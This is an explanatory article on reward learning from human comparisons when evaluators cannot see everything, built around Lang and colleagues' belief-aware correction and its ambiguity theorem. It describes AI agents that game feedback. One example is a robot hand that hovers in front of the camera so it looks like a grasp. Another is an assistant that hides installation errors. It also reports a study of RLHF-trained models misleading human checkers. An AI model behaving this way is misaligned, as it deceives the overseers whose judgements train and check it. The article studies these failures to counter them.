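# Reward learning that models what evaluators believe about outcomes they did not see

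## What does feedback tell us when the evaluator did not see what happened?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which software uses a person's judgements of an AI system's behaviour to infer what that person wants. Developers use it when they cannot write the goal down. Nobody has a formula for a well-cleaned table or a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two attempts. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude among the systems tuned with RLHF or its variants. The evaluator is the person who judges the behaviour or, in many experiments, a program that stands in for that person.

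Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran the method as a loop in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A program, called the agent, acts in a simulated environment. The software picks pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent's behaviour, and an evaluator marks which clip is better. A neural network learns to score behaviour so that its scores predict the evaluator's choices, and the agent learns by trial and error to earn high scores. They taught a simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the evaluator's time.

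Standard analyses of the loop assume that the evaluator saw and understood everything that mattered in the clips. When that is false, the feedback still carries information about the evaluator's values, but the software has to interpret it differently.

### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, describes an early case. Evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot that was being trained to grasp an object, and judged its attempts. The robot learned to hold its hand in the camera's line of sight to the object, which looked like a grasp on the video, and the evaluators approved. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

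One can read the evaluators' approval as a judgment of what happened or of what they thought had happened. The training software used the first reading. The hand hovered in front of the ball and the evaluator liked the clip, so the software treated hovering as good. But the evaluator liked the clip because they believed the hand had closed on the ball, so on the second reading they were approving of grasping. Lang and Forré (2025) use this case in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* to motivate the second reading. If the developer knows that the evaluator believed they saw a grasp, the developer can credit the approval to grasping and encourage that from then on.

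Under the second reading, though, we learn something about grasping but not how good hovering is, because the evaluator never knowingly judged a hover.

### How comparisons become a reward

To say more than this takes some notation. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. A trajectory, τ, is the full sequence of states that occurred while the agent acted. The reward R is what a single state is worth to the evaluator, and the return G is what the whole trajectory is worth, usually the sum of the rewards along it:

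G(τ) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later states count for less. The evaluator cannot simply announce R or G, so the software has to infer them from choices, and for that it needs a choice model, an assumed rule linking valuations to choices. The usual rule goes back to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952:

P(evaluator prefers τ to τ′) = σ(β · [G(τ) − G(τ′)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

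The sigmoid function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If two trajectories are equally good, the evaluator picks each with probability 50%. With β = 1, the evaluator picks a trajectory that is better by one unit about 73% of the time, and one that is better by three units about 95% of the time. The parameter β sets how reliable the evaluator is. When β is high, the evaluator almost always picks the better trajectory even if the difference is small, and when β is near zero, the evaluator picks almost at random.

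The rule also runs backwards. Suppose an evaluator compares the same two trajectories so many times that the software knows the probability p of preferring the first. Then the difference in return is ln(p/(1 − p))/β, and no other difference would have produced that p. Take any one trajectory as a fixed point, measure every other against it, and the whole return function follows, except for a constant that one could add to all trajectories alike. The constant does no harm. If every trajectory is worth five units more, the best way to behave stays the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved the theorem behind this result. (The rewards of single states can remain undetermined, since different rewards can add up to equivalent returns.)

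An evaluator who never erred would reveal the order of the trajectories but not how much better one is than another. An agent facing uncertain outcomes needs to know this to decide whether a safe, middling result beats a gamble between a very good one and a bad one. The evaluator's mistakes provide this information, because the rate at which the evaluator picks the worse option shows how close the two were. The guarantee therefore holds only for noise of this exact form and for unlimited data, as Skalse and colleagues stress.

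People don't follow this rule exactly. Christiano and colleagues assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even on obvious pairs. The rule may also be wrong about what people compare. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) explain in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that most work assumes people compare summed rewards, but an earlier study found that a rule based on regret fit human choices better. Regret measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available. The two rules can disagree because a clip can have a higher total reward but show worse decisions. The standard choice model is therefore a convenient assumption, and any method that builds on it could go wrong if the assumption is false.

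### What changes when the evaluator sees only part

An observation, o, is the part of the trajectory that the evaluator saw, such as a video from one angle or a log of commands. The observation model specifies the probability of each observation given each trajectory. Lang and colleagues represent the evaluator's belief about what happened, after seeing o, as a probability B(τ | o) for every possible trajectory τ. These probabilities must add up to one, but they don't have to be accurate or well reasoned. The belief matrix B contains these probabilities, with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory.

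The evaluator still cares about what really happened, but they can only judge an observation by the return they expect given what they saw. This expected return is the average of G over the trajectories they consider possible, weighted by B. Their choices follow the same sigmoid rule as before, with expected returns in place of the true ones.

Naive learning is reward learning that ignores all this and treats each choice as a comparison of the trajectories themselves. Lang and colleagues worked out what it infers when each trajectory always produces the same observation, O(τ), and the supply of comparisons is unlimited. Up to the usual constant, the result is

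G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | O(τ)) · G(τ′), summing over all trajectories τ′

Naive learning assigns each trajectory the return the evaluator expected based on what they saw, so two trajectories that look the same to the evaluator get the same return, even if their true returns are very different.

In an invented example with the robot hand, a grasp is worth 1, a hover and a visible miss are each worth 0, and β = 1. A grasp and a hover look identical from this camera, and an evaluator who sees either one thinks a grasp is 80% likely, so the clip is worth 0.8 to them. They prefer it to a visible miss about 69% of the time, whether or not the hand grasped the ball, and they split evenly between a grasp and a hover. Naive learning therefore assigns 0 to the miss and 0.8 to both the grasp and the hover. Each choice was reasonable given what the evaluator saw, and more comparisons of the same kind would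 only confirm the error. Training on these scores rewards the agent equally for grasping and hovering, so it will probably learn to hover if that is easier.

Lang and colleagues name two ways in which an agent trained like this can go wrong, compared with an agent that maximizes the true return. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better to the evaluator than the optimal agent would, and the evaluator overestimates its results by more. The robot hand is an example, as is an assistant that hides the error messages from a failed software installation. In overjustification, the agent earns less true return than the optimal agent, and the evaluator underestimates its results by less. Their example is a PhD student who spends an entire weekly hour with an advisor reviewing last week's work, when fifteen minutes would have been enough and the rest could have been spent on what to do next.

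Here, "deceptive" describes the behaviour's effect and does not imply that the agent intends anything. Lang and colleagues studied the case where the trajectory fully determines the observations. They proved that if a behaviour scores highest under naive learning but is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal behaviour does not score equally high, then the first behaviour must show at least one of these two failures.

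### Not seeing and not understanding

An evaluator can form a false belief because something was missing from view. This is mostly what happened with the robot hand, where a single camera conveyed depth poorly and the white lines supplied the missing depth information. The same problem is now common in systems that act through software tools. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that developers judge language-model agents mainly on final outcomes, without checking the actions that led to them.

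An evaluator can also see everything and still get it wrong. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture. The evaluator may have every line on the page but lack the competence to tell whether the argument is correct, and observing more would not help. Christiano and colleagues found a milder case in their experiments. Their agent failed to get past the first level of the Atari game Qbert when it learned from real people, and they suspected this was because the short clips people judged can be "confusing and difficult to evaluate".

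Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave evaluators a long passage, a question about it, a language model's answer with a supporting argument, and three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In a second task, evaluators had ten minutes to check a computer program and could run it on their own test cases. After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators accepted their wrong answers more often. The rate rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task and from 30% to 48% in the programming task.

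How much of that rise ordinary training would cause is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report serious faults they found in the study's code. During training on the reading task, the software cut the stories so short that some 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough to determine the answer, and the reward model never saw the story at all. The model therefore mostly could not learn to be right, but it could still learn to be persuasive. When they reran one version of the task with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and scores no longer rose without accuracy. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their objection weakens the claim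 that standard RLHF makes people markedly easier to fool, but it does not affect the original finding that even before RLHF, people who had the whole passage accepted about four in ten wrong answers.

Missing information and poor understanding require somewhat different descriptions of the evaluator's belief. In the robot hand example, the evaluator is unsure which of two events took place, so their belief can be described well with probabilities over trajectories. The reader of a proof knows exactly which symbols are on the page but is mistaken about a property of them. For such cases, Lang and Forré describe belief as a judgement of how strongly each relevant property is present.

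### The proposed correction

Both papers by Lang and his co-authors propose keeping the evaluator's feedback but changing what it is taken as evidence of. Belief-aware learning treats a choice between two clips as a choice between what the evaluator believed the clips showed, and looks for the return function that, given those beliefs, would have produced the choices. This requires knowing what the evaluator saw, what they concluded from it, and how their valuations turned into choices. Developers often know the first fairly well because they chose the camera or the log, and for the third they can use the standard choice model, despite its flaws. What the evaluator concluded is much harder to find out, because it can differ from one evaluator to the next and the feedback does not record it.

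## How is a belief written into the calculation that infers the reward?

Assuming for now that the developer knows what the evaluator concludes from every observation, Lang and colleagues write the expected returns and the resulting choices as a short matrix calculation.

### From beliefs to choices

The robot hand has a small belief matrix. The evaluator sees the hand either over the ball or beside it, and one of three things has happened:

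| The evaluator sees | Grasp | Hover | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the ball | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Hand beside the ball | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a grasp worth 1 and the other outcomes worth 0, as before, the rows give expected returns of 0.8 and 0. In matrix notation this is the product B·G, which has one entry per observation:

(B·G)(o) = Σ B(τ | o) · G(τ), summing over all trajectories τ

The sigmoid rule then turns the difference between two expected returns into a probability:

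P(evaluator prefers o to o′) = σ(β · [(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)])

With β = 1 this gives σ(0.8), the 69% from which naive learning inferred that a grasp and a hover are equally good. From the same 69%, belief-aware learning concludes only that

0.8 · G(grasp) + 0.2 · G(hover) − G(miss) = 0.8

The true returns satisfy this equation, and so do many false ones, because one equation cannot fix two unknowns.

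### Fitting the reward

The software doesn't solve such equations one at a time. It starts with a guess at the reward of every state and adjusts the guess until it predicts the evaluator's choices as well as it can. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly a guess predicts them. For N comparisons, with y = 1 if the evaluator preferred the first observation and y = 0 otherwise, it is

L = −(1/N) Σ [y · ln P(o ≻ o′) + (1 − y) · ln P(o′ ≻ o)]

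where o ≻ o′ means that the evaluator prefers o to o′. For each comparison, the software adds the guessed rewards into returns, multiplies by B and puts the difference through the sigmoid. The loss depends on the probability that this gave to the choice the evaluator actually made. If the model gave that choice 69%, the comparison adds 0.37 to the sum. If the evaluator picked the other clip, which the model gave 31%, it adds 1.17. Every step is smooth, so the software can work out which small changes to the rewards would lower the loss, make them, and repeat.

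Christiano and colleagues trained their reward model on essentially the same loss, without the multiplication by B. Lang and colleagues proved that, with this multiplication, the rewards that minimize the loss are exactly those that would have produced the evaluator's choice frequencies. The proof assumes that data are unlimited, every observation has some chance of occurring, and the model can represent any reward.

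The developer has to supply B and β by hand. If one value of β fits all the choices, assuming the wrong value changes the scale of the inferred returns but not which behaviour is best, because the formula contains only the product of β and the returns. For example, a developer who assumes β = 1 when it is really 2 will infer returns twice as large as the true ones.

Using a single β for a mixed group of evaluators can cause errors in the inferred reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, the standard model assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism, though in practice they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. If half the evaluators always pick the better clip and the other half pick at random, the better clip wins 75% of the time, however much better it is. With β = 1, the software would infer a reward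 difference of 1.1 whether the true difference was 5 or 500.

B is much harder to supply, because it has a column for every possible trajectory. With ten possible states, there can be up to 10²⁰ sequences of twenty states. Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic that people hold probabilities over whole state sequences, and prohibitive for a developer to write them down.

### Deriving the belief from Bayes' rule

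A developer could avoid filling in B entry by entry by assuming that the evaluator reasons correctly from what they know. Lang and colleagues show how to compute B in that case. They suppose that the evaluator understands the environment but is unsure about the agent's policy, π, which is the rule that gives the agent's probability of taking each action in each state. The calculation uses five ingredients:

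- the policy prior B(π), which is how likely the evaluator thinks each policy is before seeing anything
- the probability P₀(s₀) of starting in each state
- the probability π(a | s) that a given policy takes action a in state s
- the transition probability T(s′ | s, a) that this action leads to state s′
- the probability P_O(o | s) that the evaluator sees o when the state is s

The evaluator begins with the policy prior and the starting probabilities, weighted by how well each starting state fits the first observation. After each new observation they update their belief about the policy and the states so far:

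new belief ∝ P_O(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) · [Σ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a) · π(a | sₜ)] · old belief, summing over actions a

The term in brackets is the chance that this policy would have moved the environment from its previous state to the new one. The term before it is the chance that the new state would have looked the way it did. The sign ∝ means that the evaluator rescales the final results so that they add up to one. Summing over policies then gives a probability for each trajectory, and these probabilities form a row of B.

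A made-up example shows where the 80% for the robot hand could come from. Suppose the evaluator thinks two policies are equally likely. The competent one grasps the ball on 80% of attempts, the poor one only hovers over it on 20%, and both visibly miss on the rest. The evaluator then sees the hand over the ball, which happens four times as often with the competent policy as with the poor one. So the evaluator becomes 80% sure that the policy is competent and therefore that the hand grasped the ball.

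Then the agent makes a second attempt in the same clip and visibly misses. The poor policy misses four times as often, so the evaluator returns to 50% on which policy the agent is using, and the probability that the first attempt was a grasp also falls to 50%. If the second attempt had looked like another grasp, that probability would have risen to 94%. Later events in a clip can therefore change what the evaluator believes happened earlier.

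The evaluator's estimate depends heavily on their prior about the policy. An evaluator who started out 90% sure that the policy was poor would put the chance of a grasp at only 31% after the first attempt, and the developer has to guess what prior the evaluator holds.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, use Bayesian updating in a similar likelihood that takes much less computation. Their software estimates the transition and observation probabilities from recorded actions and observations. At each step of a recorded trajectory, it updates a belief about the current state only and averages the reward over that belief. It then compares the trajectories' total rewards using the usual sigmoid rule. The number of operations grows with the number of steps times the square of the number of states. For twenty steps and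 ten states, that is on the order of 2,000 operations, compared with 10²⁰ columns. Because the actions are recorded, the software needs no policy prior.

The savings come with restrictions. The software scores each step with the belief held at that moment, so a later observation cannot revise the score the way the visible miss revised the score of the first grasp above. Zolnouri and Cayci also assume that the evaluator's choices follow the beliefs of an ideal reasoner who has the correct model of the environment. Errors in the learned model therefore make the software's beliefs differ from the evaluator's. In their bound on the error of the inferred reward, more comparisons reduce the sampling error but do not directly reduce the error from wrong beliefs.

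The main results of Lang and colleagues don't depend on the evaluator reasoning this well. The evaluator's beliefs about what happened can be wrong, as long as the developer models those beliefs correctly. If an evaluator takes every clean log as proof of success, the row for a clean log has a 1 under "success" and zeros elsewhere.

### Comparisons as reward-rational choices

The belief-aware rule is a special case of an older and more general one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human feedback as a choice from a set of options. The set may be implicit: someone who switches a robot off could also have left it running. A grounding function links each option to the trajectories it stands for, with a probability for each. If Ḡ(c) is the average return of the trajectories that option c stands for, the person chooses c with probability

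P(c) = exp(β · Ḡ(c)) / Σ exp(β · Ḡ(c′)), summing over all options c′

With two options, this reduces to the sigmoid rule. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the person settles, on average, for something within a fixed distance of the best option, and as little else as possible. A larger distance gives a smaller β.

Switching the robot off stands for the trajectory in which it stays where it is from then on. The instruction to avoid the rug stands for all trajectories that do so, each equally likely. Studies found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations, so punishing the robot stands for the trajectory the person had expected, even if it never happened. In an ordinary comparison, each clip stands for itself. Lang and colleagues change only this last case, so that a clip stands for everything the evaluator thinks may have happened, with probabilities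 from the belief matrix.

Belief-aware comparisons are fairly easy to combine with other feedback. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the separate pieces of feedback, which is valid if the pieces are independent once the reward is fixed. They also warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

The general rule also assumes that the evaluator averages over everything that may have happened and then chooses, with some noise, based on that average. The evaluator could instead settle on one guess about what happened and judge the clip as if that guess were true. For the robot hand, the difference is small when β = 1. The evaluator picks the apparent grasp over the miss 69% of the time if they average and 68% if they guess. When β = 5, the figures are 98% and 89%. A developer who assumes averaging when people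 actually guess would therefore misread the choices of careful evaluators, those with a high β, the most.

### When the software does not know what the evaluator saw

The calculation so far assumes that the software has a record of the observation each choice was based on. This is reasonable when a program generated the video or log, because the program can store a copy. But if an evaluator watches a physical robot from across a room, the software may have a full record of the robot's movements and no record of what the evaluator noticed.

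Lang and colleagues handle this case with the observation model. The software knows the two trajectories, τ and τ′, and averages over everything the evaluator may have seen:

P(evaluator prefers τ to τ′) = Σ P_O(o | τ) · P_O(o′ | τ′) · σ(β · [(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)]), summing over all pairs of observations o and o′

The evaluator's uncertainty about what happened goes inside the sigmoid, as part of B·G, because the evaluator takes it into account when choosing. The software's uncertainty about what the evaluator saw goes outside the sigmoid, because the evaluator saw something definite and chose based on that.

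To recover the reward, the software has to reverse the observation model and then the belief matrix. It uses the choice frequencies for pairs of trajectories to work out the frequencies for pairs of observations, then uses those to work out the returns. Lang and colleagues proved that this succeeds, up to the usual additive constant, if neither the observation model nor the belief matrix makes different cases indistinguishable.

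### A worked example with two actions

Lang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an agent that takes a single action, either a or b. Action a is worth −1 and action b is worth 2, so the true gap is 3. With probability 2/3 the evaluator sees the action the agent took, and with probability 1/3 they see the other one. Before looking, they consider both actions equally likely, so by Bayes' rule they assign probability 2/3 to the action they see. The example sets β to 1.

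An evaluator who sees *a* expects a return of 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 2 = 0. An evaluator who sees *b* expects 1/3 · (−1) + 2/3 · 2 = 1. An evaluator who sees *a* on one side and *b* on the other prefers the side showing *a* with probability σ(−1) = 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27.

Now let the agent really take a in one trial and b in the other. The evaluator can see four different things:

| Seen when the agent took a | Seen when the agent took b | How often | Chance of preferring the real a |
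|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | 4/9 | 0.27 |
| a | a | 2/9 | 0.50 |
| b | b | 2/9 | 0.50 |
| b | a | 1/9 | 0.73 |

Weighting the last column by how often each case occurs gives a probability of (2 + e)/(3(1 + e)), or about 42%, that the evaluator picks the worse action. If they had seen everything correctly and known that they had, they would have picked it less than 5% of the time.

The software receives only the frequency p = 0.423 and has to recover the value 3 from it. Let x be the probability that the evaluator prefers an apparent a to an apparent b. From the table, p = 4/9 · x + 2/9 + 1/9 · (1 − x), which simplifies to p = (x + 1)/3. Solving for x undoes the observation model and gives x = 3p − 1 = 0.269.

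To correct for the evaluator's belief, the software first converts x into a difference in expected returns, ln(0.269/0.731) = −1. This means that what looks like a is worth 1 less to the evaluator than what looks like b. But the evaluator isn't certain of what they see. Seeing a instead of b raises their probability for a only from 1/3 to 2/3, so the difference in expected returns is a third of the real gap. Multiplying by 3 gives the correct answer, that b is worth 3 more than a.

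Naive learning takes the 42% at face value and infers a gap of ln((1 + 2e)/(2 + e)), or about 0.31. (The average returns the evaluator expected would give a gap of 1/3. Lang and colleagues point out that naive learning does not simply recover these averages when observations are random, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms.) One can also correct for only one of the two layers:

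| What the software takes into account | Inferred gap |
|---|---|
| Neither layer | 0.31 |
| The evaluator's belief only | 0.93 |
| The observation model only | 1.00 |
| Both | 3.00 |

All four versions rank a and b correctly, so an agent that only has to choose between them will choose b. The size of the gap matters when other things also affect the choice. If b used up resources that the developer valued at 2, it would still be worth doing, but only the software that accounts for both layers would produce that result.

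The full correction needs much more data, though, because it multiplies small errors in p by about 46 when converting p into the gap. With 1,000 comparisons, chance typically moves the inferred gap by about 0.7 in either direction. For an evaluator who saw everything correctly, the figure would be 0.15, so the noisy evaluator needs to make about 23 times as many comparisons for the same precision.

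With very little data, the calculation can fail to produce a finite estimate. Even an evaluator who never preferred an apparent a to an apparent b would pick the real a in one third of comparisons, because they sometimes see the wrong action. If the observed frequency is one third or less, no finite reward gap fits it, and the loss keeps falling as the estimated gap grows. With 30 comparisons, this would happen by chance about one time in five. The software therefore needs a limit on how large the rewards can be, such as the one Zolnouri and Cayci build into their estimator.

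## If the belief is known exactly, how much of the reward can be recovered?

Unlimited comparisons remove chance errors, but belief-aware learning may still be unable to distinguish some return functions. The robot-hand equation, 0.8 · G(grasp) + 0.2 · G(hover) − G(miss) = 0.8, holds for the true returns of 1 for grasping, 0 for hovering and 0 for missing, but also for returns of 0, 4 and 0. An evaluator with the second set of returns, who values only hovering, would choose between the clips in exactly the same way. Lang and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity remains in general when the developer knows the belief matrix and the choice model exactly.

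### The ambiguity theorem

A return function is feedback-compatible if it would have produced the same choice probabilities as the true one. These probabilities depend on the returns only through the expected returns B·G, so they stay the same under any change in the returns that averages to zero in every row of the belief matrix B. The set of all such changes is the kernel of B, written ker B. For the robot hand, one such change takes 1 from the grasp and adds 4 to the hover, because −0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 4 = 0. The kernel consists of all multiples of this change.

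Some changes in the kernel may be impossible for another reason, which is that the return has to be a sum of state rewards. This sum can be written as a matrix, Γ, with a row for each trajectory and a column for each state. Each entry counts the trajectory's visits to that state, with later visits discounted by γ. Multiplying Γ by a list of state rewards gives the return of every trajectory, so the image of Γ, written im Γ, is the set of all return functions that state rewards can produce. With ten states and twenty steps there can be 10²⁰ trajectories, but the ten state rewards determine all their returns, so very few of the conceivable return functions lie in im Γ.

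Theorem 5.2 of Lang and colleagues states that a return function G̃ is feedback-compatible exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here c is a constant, and ∩ means G′ must belong to both sets. The paper calls ker B ∩ im Γ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, unlimited comparisons determine the return function up to a constant. Otherwise, no learning algorithm can identify the true return function without further assumptions.

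Suppose G̃ and G produce the same choice probabilities. The sigmoid function gives different probabilities for different inputs, so G̃ and G must give the same difference in expected return between any two observations. Then B·G̃ and B·G differ by the same constant c everywhere. Each row of B adds up to one, so B leaves constants unchanged. Hence B·(G̃ − G − c) = 0, and G̃ − G − c is in the kernel. It is also in the image, because G̃ and G are sums of state rewards, and any constant can be written as such a sum by spreading it evenly over the steps. Conversely, adding an element of the kernel to G does not change B·G, and adding a constant changes both sides of every comparison equally, so neither changes the choice probabilities.

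This ambiguity can change which behaviour is best, unlike a better-known ambiguity in the rewards of single states. If every trajectory passes through state x and then state y, and γ = 1, adding 1 to the reward of x and subtracting 1 from the reward of y changes no return. Potential shaping is a well-known family of such changes, in which the additions to the rewards cancel along the trajectory. Under the usual technical assumptions, it only adds the same constant to every return, so the best behaviour stays the same. A nonzero element of the ambiguity can't be a constant, because B maps it to zero but leaves constants unchanged. Adding it to the return therefore always makes some trajectories better relative to others. A small addition may leave the best policy in place, but a large enough one can make hovering better than grasping.

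### When different trajectories look the same

Suppose each trajectory determines its observation, and at least two trajectories produce the same observation. Then B has fewer rows than columns, because there are fewer observations than trajectories, so it is never invertible. If the evaluator gives some probability to every trajectory that fits what they saw and none to the rest, the feedback leaves k − 1 degrees of freedom in the returns of each group of k trajectories that look the same. If the return function had no structure, the feedback could therefore never determine it.

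However, returns have structure, which sometimes closes the gap. Lang and colleagues give an example in which an agent starts in state S, may pass through A, B or C, and ends in T, where it stays. A and T look the same to the evaluator. If the evaluator sees only this ambiguous view after the agent leaves S, the agent may have gone straight to T or visited A first. The returns of these two trajectories differ by R(A) − R(T), which the evaluator cannot judge from that clip.

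But the agent can also go from A to C. The evaluator recognises this trajectory because an agent that had reached T could not have left it. Comparing this trajectory with the one that goes straight from S to C reveals R(A) − R(T), the number that was missing. If A is very bad, naive learning teaches the agent to make a needless detour through B or C so that the evaluator does not suspect a visit to A.

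Timing can also supply the missing information. Another of their examples has one visible state and two hidden ones that look alike but tend to last for different lengths of time. To put a story to it, imagine a robot that leaves the camera's view either to sweep a back room or to idle there. Sweeping is worth 2 per step, idling is worth −1, and being in view is worth 0. The evaluator knows the robot's habits and reasons correctly. After an absence of one step, they think it was idling with probability 80%. Sweeping usually takes longer, so after an absence of two steps they consider both equally likely. With γ = 1, their choices reveal the expected return of each clip compared with one in which the robot never leaves:

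- one step away: 0.2 · R(sweep) + 0.8 · R(idle) = −0.4
- two steps away: R(sweep) + R(idle) = 1

These two equations have only one solution, R(sweep) = 2 and R(idle) = −1, so the software recovers the reward for both activities even though the evaluator never knew what the robot was doing out of view.

If sweeping and idling lasted equally long, the equations would give the same information and the recovery would fail. If the durations were only similar, the recovery would be sensitive to small errors. For example, if the evaluator thought a one-step absence was 55% likely to be idling, an error of 0.1 in that clip's value would shift the inferred value of sweeping by 1. With the original 80%, the shift would be 0.17. Both cases are equally recoverable under the theorem because it assumes unlimited data.

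Knowing that return is a sum of state rewards does not narrow the ambiguity when the agent makes a single choice and each choice leads to its own state. Every return function is then possible, so the ambiguity is the whole kernel. Lang and colleagues give an example with three actions, two of which look alike. However poor one of the look-alike actions is, some reward function compatible with the feedback ranks it highest. This matters for language models, where the reward is often assigned to a complete response, as in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026). If a developer gives an agent's whole run a single score, there are no shared states through which a clip the evaluator understood could help determine the reward of one they did not. Longer tasks may or may not have this problem. Of the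 two software-installation tasks that Lang and colleagues analysed, one keeps a dangerous ambiguity and the other has none.

### When the view is only noisy

Noise can be much less harmful than look-alike trajectories. Suppose there are as many possible observations as trajectories, the observation model is an invertible matrix, and the evaluator updates by Bayes' rule from a prior that gives every trajectory some probability. Lang and colleagues proved that B is then invertible too. Bayes' rule produces B from the observation model by swapping its rows with its columns and multiplying them by nonzero numbers, which doesn't affect whether a matrix has an inverse.

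The software can therefore recover the return up to a constant, even if it has no record of what the evaluator saw. It did so in the earlier example with two actions, where it recovered the true gap of 3.

One might expect this to work whenever each trajectory has its own pattern of observations, but that isn't enough. Their counterexample has three actions and three possible observations:

| Action taken | Chance of first observation | Chance of second | Chance of third |
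|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| b | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| c | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

The matrix has no inverse because the row for c is the average of the rows for a and b. If the evaluator starts out thinking all three actions are equally likely, adding 1 to the rewards of a and b and subtracting 2 from the reward of c changes none of the expected returns. An evaluator who judges each clip after one look therefore gives the same judgments under both sets of rewards, even though someone who could look at the same action many times would eventually know which action it was.

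### A compatible reward can be worse than the naive one

Knowing the evaluator's belief does not guarantee better behaviour. Lang and colleagues show this with an example of three actions, with numbers added here for illustration. Actions a and b look the same and are each worth 0, while c looks different and is worth 1. When the evaluator sees the view that a and b share, they think the two actions are equally likely. Naive learning gives a and b the value the evaluator expected, which is 0, and gives c the value 1, so the agent correctly picks c.

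Belief-aware learning establishes only that the average reward of a and b is 1 less than the reward of c. Rewards of 2 for a, −2 for b and 1 for c fit the feedback, but an agent trained on them wrongly picks a. Up to a constant, the compatible rewards are t for a, −t for b and 1 for c, where t can be any number. The agent wrongly picks a if t is above 1 and b if t is below −1. Naive learning does well here only because it gives look-alike actions equal rewards, and the true rewards of a and b happen to be equal.

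On other tasks, naive learning fails no matter how the evaluator chooses. In another example by Lang and colleagues, actions a, b and c lead to states of the same names, except that action c occasionally leads to state a. Action c is the best choice, but the evaluator, who recognises state a, cannot tell state b from state c. Naive learning must therefore give states b and c the same score. If that score is higher than state a's, the agent picks action b, because action c sometimes leads to state a. If it is lower, the agent picks action a. If all three states score the same, the agent has no reason to prefer action c.

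This holds for any pattern of choices based on what the evaluator sees, so making evaluators more careful or more suspicious would not solve the problem. Belief-aware learning allows b and c to have different rewards and keeps the true reward among the candidates. But the feedback determines only a weighted average of the two rewards, so something else is needed to determine each one.

### Settling what the feedback leaves open

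A developer can add an assumption about the reward. For the robot hand, a natural assumption is that a hover is worth the same as a miss, since neither picks up the ball. Combined with the equation from the feedback, this correctly implies that a grasp is worth 1 more than either. However, only the assumption distinguishes the value of a grasp from that of a hover, and if it were false, the developer could not tell from the feedback.

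Assumptions can also enter unnoticed through the fitting procedure. Many procedures favour small rewards. Developers often add a mild penalty on large rewards, and a simple stepwise fit that starts with every reward at zero finds the rewards with the smallest sum of squares that explain the choices. For the robot hand, these are about 0.38 for a grasp, 0.10 for a hover and −0.48 for a miss, so the agent correctly grasps. But favouring small rewards assigns most of the credit to whichever outcome the evaluator thought most likely. If a sceptical evaluator has the same values but thinks an apparent grasp is only 20% likely to be real, the smallest rewards are 0.02 for a grasp and 0.10 for a hover, and the agent learns to hover.

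The learner can look for behaviour that is acceptable under all the compatible rewards instead of picking one. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) compares the main ways to choose between treatment plans when the data only confine each plan's value to an interval. Ranking the plans by a single estimate can reverse their true order. Putting a probability on each possibility brings back the kind of assumption that the intervals were meant to avoid. The other two options are rules based on the worst case. The maximin rule picks the policy whose lowest possible value is highest. The minimax-regret rule picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how far the policy falls short of the best policy under the same candidate reward. The paper adopts maximin, partly because it can be computed step by step, while regret makes the assessment of each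 plan depend on all the others.

The ambiguity poses a special difficulty for both rules, because it has no limit. If a compatible reward can add 4 to the hover, another can add 4,000. For the robot hand, assume that the agent can reliably grasp, hover or miss as it chooses. The rules then lead to the following behaviour:

| How the learner settles the rest | Evaluator thinks a grasp 80% likely | Evaluator thinks a grasp 20% likely |
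|---|---|---|
| Assume a hover equals a miss | Always grasp | Always grasp |
| Prefer the smallest rewards | Always grasp | Always hover |
| Maximin, measured against a miss | Grasp 80%, hover 20% | Grasp 20%, hover 80% |
| Minimax regret, rewards between 0 and 1 | Grasp 80%, hover 20% | Grasp 50%, hover 50% |

The maximin agent grasps exactly as often as the evaluator believes it does. The evaluator's valuation of these clips is then right on average, so the agent is guaranteed that value whatever the true reward is. Any other mixture of grasps and hovers could be arbitrarily bad. An agent that could not randomise would do even worse under the maximin rule. It would miss on purpose, because a visible miss is the only outcome whose value is known.

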